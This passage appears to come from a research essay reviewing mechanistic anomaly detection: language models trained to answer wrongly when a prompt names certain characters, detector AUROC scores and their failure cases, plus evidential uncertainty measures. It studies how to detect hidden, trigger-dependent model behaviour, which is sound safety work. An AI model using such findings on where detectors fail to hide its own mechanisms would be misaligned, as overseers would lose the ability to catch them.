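Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, studied anomalies that are harder to see in the output. They trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it mentions Bob. In an addition task, for example, Bob always adds one to the first digit of the sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. In other tasks, Bob's rule often gives the right answer, and then the two mechanisms produce the same output.

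EleutherAI, the AI research organization where Johnston and Belrose work, had run an earlier version of the test. A simple detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.95 in that version, according to EleutherAI's post about the follow-up work. But every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by noticing the name. The new version pairs 16 names with correct answers and 16 with the unreliable rule. The trusted set contains only easy questions with four of the reliable names. The test set contains hard questions with 12 other names of each kind, so even its normal prompts are unlike the trusted ones.

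Johnston and colleagues trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many combinations of measurements and scoring rules. Most measured the model's activations. Others estimated how much the answer would change if part of the network were set to its average value, or tested how the model responded to a rephrased question. The table gives the detectors' average AUROC and the best detector's AUROC for seven of the tasks.

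| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | not learned | not learned |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | not learned | not learned |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | not learned | not learned |
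| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

"Not learned" means Llama did not learn to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was no anomaly to detect. The failures on city populations and sentiment are more serious, because Llama had learned the unreliable rule and the average detector still did no better than guessing. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake but are not ready for high-stakes use. The "best" columns are optimistic, since nobody could know in advance which detector would work best on a new kind of anomaly.

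The data caused part of the trouble with the science questions. Over 99 percent of the correct answers in the trusted set were "true", and over 99 percent in the test set were "false". A detector that treats the trusted set as normal will flag almost everything in such a test set as anomalous. Mismatches between trusted and test data are common, though usually less severe, because people can most easily vouch for a model's behavior on easy cases.

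The detectors did not rely on wrong answers. On Mistral, a standard activation-based detector averaged an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where both rules give the same answer and 0.79 where they differ. This is encouraging because mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to distinguish between different mechanisms that produce identical outputs.

Another result makes it less encouraging. In modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, Mistral barely learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, yet the detectors separated the groups very well. The detectors may have been picking up something about the names themselves, with little difference in how the model worked out its answers.

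Keenan and colleagues ran their own detector on a quirky arithmetic model and separated the two characters perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But they used the version that compares all the test inputs with each other, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the only characters were Alice and Bob, so their result doesn't show that the detector would succeed where Johnston and colleagues' detectors failed.

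### What does a distance measure?

Many of these detectors use the Mahalanobis distance. For a single internal value, this is the number of standard deviations from the trusted average. For a list of values a, with a trusted average μ and a table Σ of variances and covariances, the squared distance is

D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

The formula accounts for features that normally vary together. If two features are usually both high or both low, an input with one high and one low is far from normal, even if neither value is unusual alone.

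Suppose the cat network's whisker feature averages 0.8 on trusted cats, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A cat with enormous whiskers has a value of 1.3, five standard deviations above the average, so a distance detector flags it. The coverage and non-contradiction tests both pass it, because the usual explanation is that a value above 0.5 leads to "cat", and it did here. Now suppose the network labels a picture "dog" although its whisker feature is 0.8. Both tests flag the picture, but its distance from the average is zero. A distance detector would flag it only by also measuring a later step where the processing went wrong.

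If internal values follow a normal distribution, a value D standard deviations from the average has about D²/(2 ln 2) more bits of surprise than the average, or about 18 bits for the cat with enormous whiskers. This is the surprise of the internal values, whereas the coverage test uses the surprise of the output given those values.

One could also treat the trusted average and spread as a claim that normal inputs are always close to the average. A distant input would contradict that claim, making the detector a crude non-contradiction test. But the claim describes only the values seen so far, not how the network turns them into an answer. Like a completion axiom, it is false as soon as a harmless input falls outside the usual range.

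Another of Johnston and colleagues' detectors comes closer to Xu's idea of listing every mechanism that the network uses on trusted data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The detector scores each input by counting the active features that were never active on the trusted set. This is quite different in principle from measuring a distance, but the two methods performed almost identically. Their AUROC scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, and both averaged 0.74 on Llama.

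The detectors that estimate each part's effect on the answer differed more from the distance detector. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with its scores, and they sometimes did modestly better than chance where it failed. Johnston and colleagues found that simply joining the two kinds of measurement did not improve detection, though they might have been expected to complement each other because measuring effects comes closer to explaining why the network gave its answer.

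### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

Evidential classifiers distinguish two reasons for doubt. Instead of giving only a probability for each class, the network gives an amount of evidence eₖ, zero or more, for each of K classes. If S is the total evidence plus K, the belief in a class is

bₖ = eₖ / S,

and what remains is the vacuity, K/S, which measures missing evidence. Dissonance measures conflicting evidence. It is high when several classes have strong and nearly equal support. With two classes, the general formula reduces to twice the smaller belief.

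Take a network that distinguishes cats from dogs.

| Evidence for cat and dog | Probability of "cat" | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 0 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 9 and 9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary classifier would report the same 50 percent in the last two rows. Vacuity and dissonance show that the network has plenty of contradictory evidence in one case and no evidence in the other.

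High vacuity is similar to a failure of coverage. Dissonance is a looser match for a failure of non-contradiction, because it measures conflict between two possible answers, whereas the non-contradiction test checks for conflict between the usual explanation and what the network did. The network learns to output both numbers, and neither comes from an explanation of its internals.

*Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared the two measures on networks of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. A classifier assigned each item to a category. One experiment tested which measure better identified the classifier's mistakes. Another left some categories out of training and tested which measure better identified items from those categories. The AUROC scores on three collections of papers were as follows.

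| Collection | Mistakes: vacuity | Mistakes: dissonance | Unfamiliar items: vacuity | Unfamiliar items: dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Citeseer | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Pubmed | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Dissonance, which measures conflicting evidence, was better at finding mistakes, while vacuity, which measures a lack of supporting evidence, was better at finding unfamiliar items, both here and in three other collections. If the same pattern held for mechanistic detectors, a test for missing support would be the better choice for wholly new kinds of anomaly.

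But vacuity's performance depended on Zhao and colleagues training their classifier to assign little evidence to items many links away from any labeled example. Without this training, vacuity's AUROC on unfamiliar items in a collection of Amazon photography products fell from 0.93 to 0.64, below dissonance's 0.78. With a standard evidential classifier, vacuity also scored below dissonance on that collection and on one of computer products. A network's output does not automatically reflect a lack of evidence, so someone has to specify what it should output when it has none, just as ARC has to specify G's default estimate.

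*EVINET* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate module for each measure. The dissonance module detects mistakes. The vacuity module constructs a description of "none of the known categories" and estimates how well each item fits it. On the Amazon photography products, adding the vacuity module to an otherwise complete system reduced the share of unfamiliar items that it accepted as familiar from 8.0 to 4.8 percent, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar items. The addition barely changed the detection of mistakes, so the two measures again did different jobs. However, Guan and colleagues tested each module's contribution only on this collection.

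### Is vacuity really a lack of evidence?

Later work has cast doubt on what evidential classifiers measure. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that a wide class of training methods pushes the total evidence on familiar inputs toward a fixed number that the developer sets through a tuning parameter. If that number is 100 and there are ten classes, the ideal vacuity on a familiar picture is 10/110, or about 0.09, whether the network learned from a thousand pictures or a million. Ignorance should shrink as the training set grows, but in their experiments the reported uncertainty stayed almost constant even as accuracy improved.

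Shen and colleagues conclude that these classifiers are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. They got better results by training several networks on different parts of the data, then training a single network to reproduce the spread of their outputs. This takes more computation, but the source of the uncertainty is clear, because the networks' outputs match where the data determines the answer and differ elsewhere.

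McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found a simpler problem in published results for language models. Vacuity is K/S, where K is the number of possible answers. With S = 20, a question with four options has a vacuity of 0.20, but this rises to 0.25 if the software counts five. Widely reused code counted four options for familiar questions but five for two sets of unfamiliar ones, although over 99 percent of those questions had only four. The unfamiliar questions therefore seemed to have less evidence. On one of these sets, correcting the count reduced the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.546, barely better than chance.

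With the correct count, vacuity still scored 0.918 on mathematics questions, which differ more from the general science questions used in training, and McNamara doesn't dismiss it. But the mistake shows that a test for missing support can easily measure the size of the default instead. Similarly, how surprising an uncovered "cat" is depends on whether the network has two labels or a hundred.

Vacuity may also add little to simpler signals. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) tested it on a drone-detection system. Among detections the system was confident enough to report, vacuity scored 0.82 at identifying errors and the system's ordinary confidence score reached 0.87, a difference within the margin of error. In one version of the system, vacuity did no better than chance.

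*Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) presents heat maps that mark which regions of an image contribute to each of two kinds of doubt, vacuity and dissonance. Such a map might show that the classifier has no evidence about an object in one corner, but not whether the network reached its label by its usual internal process.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have tested both coverage and non-contradiction with the same explanation of the same network. The work on vacuity and dissonance comes closest, but it does not test an explanation. Keenan and colleagues compare a form of coverage with distance measures and various backdoor defenses. None of these methods checks whether an explicit claim has become false.

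The usual benchmarks would also be poor for comparing the tests. They contain normal inputs and inputs with a trigger, but few or no inputs on which the network does something new and legitimate, like recognizing a cat by its tail for the first time. The coverage test should do worst on such inputs. Tests on unfamiliar images don't solve this problem, because flagging an unfamiliar image always counts as a success in them. Keenan and colleagues' detector did fairly well on such a test, but a mechanistic detector ought not to flag an unfamiliar image if the network handles it in the usual way.

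A fair comparison would need a network that people understand well enough to write down claims about how it works. It would also need three kinds of new input: some that the claims cover, some that depend on a harmless mechanism the claims omit, and some that depend on a harmful mechanism they omit. ARC's ten-parameter network could serve for a first attempt. Its explanation treats six regions of inputs separately, so researchers could delete the claims about one region and count how often each test flags the inputs there. They would have to add the harmful mechanism themselves, and the result might not carry over to a language model with billions of parameters.
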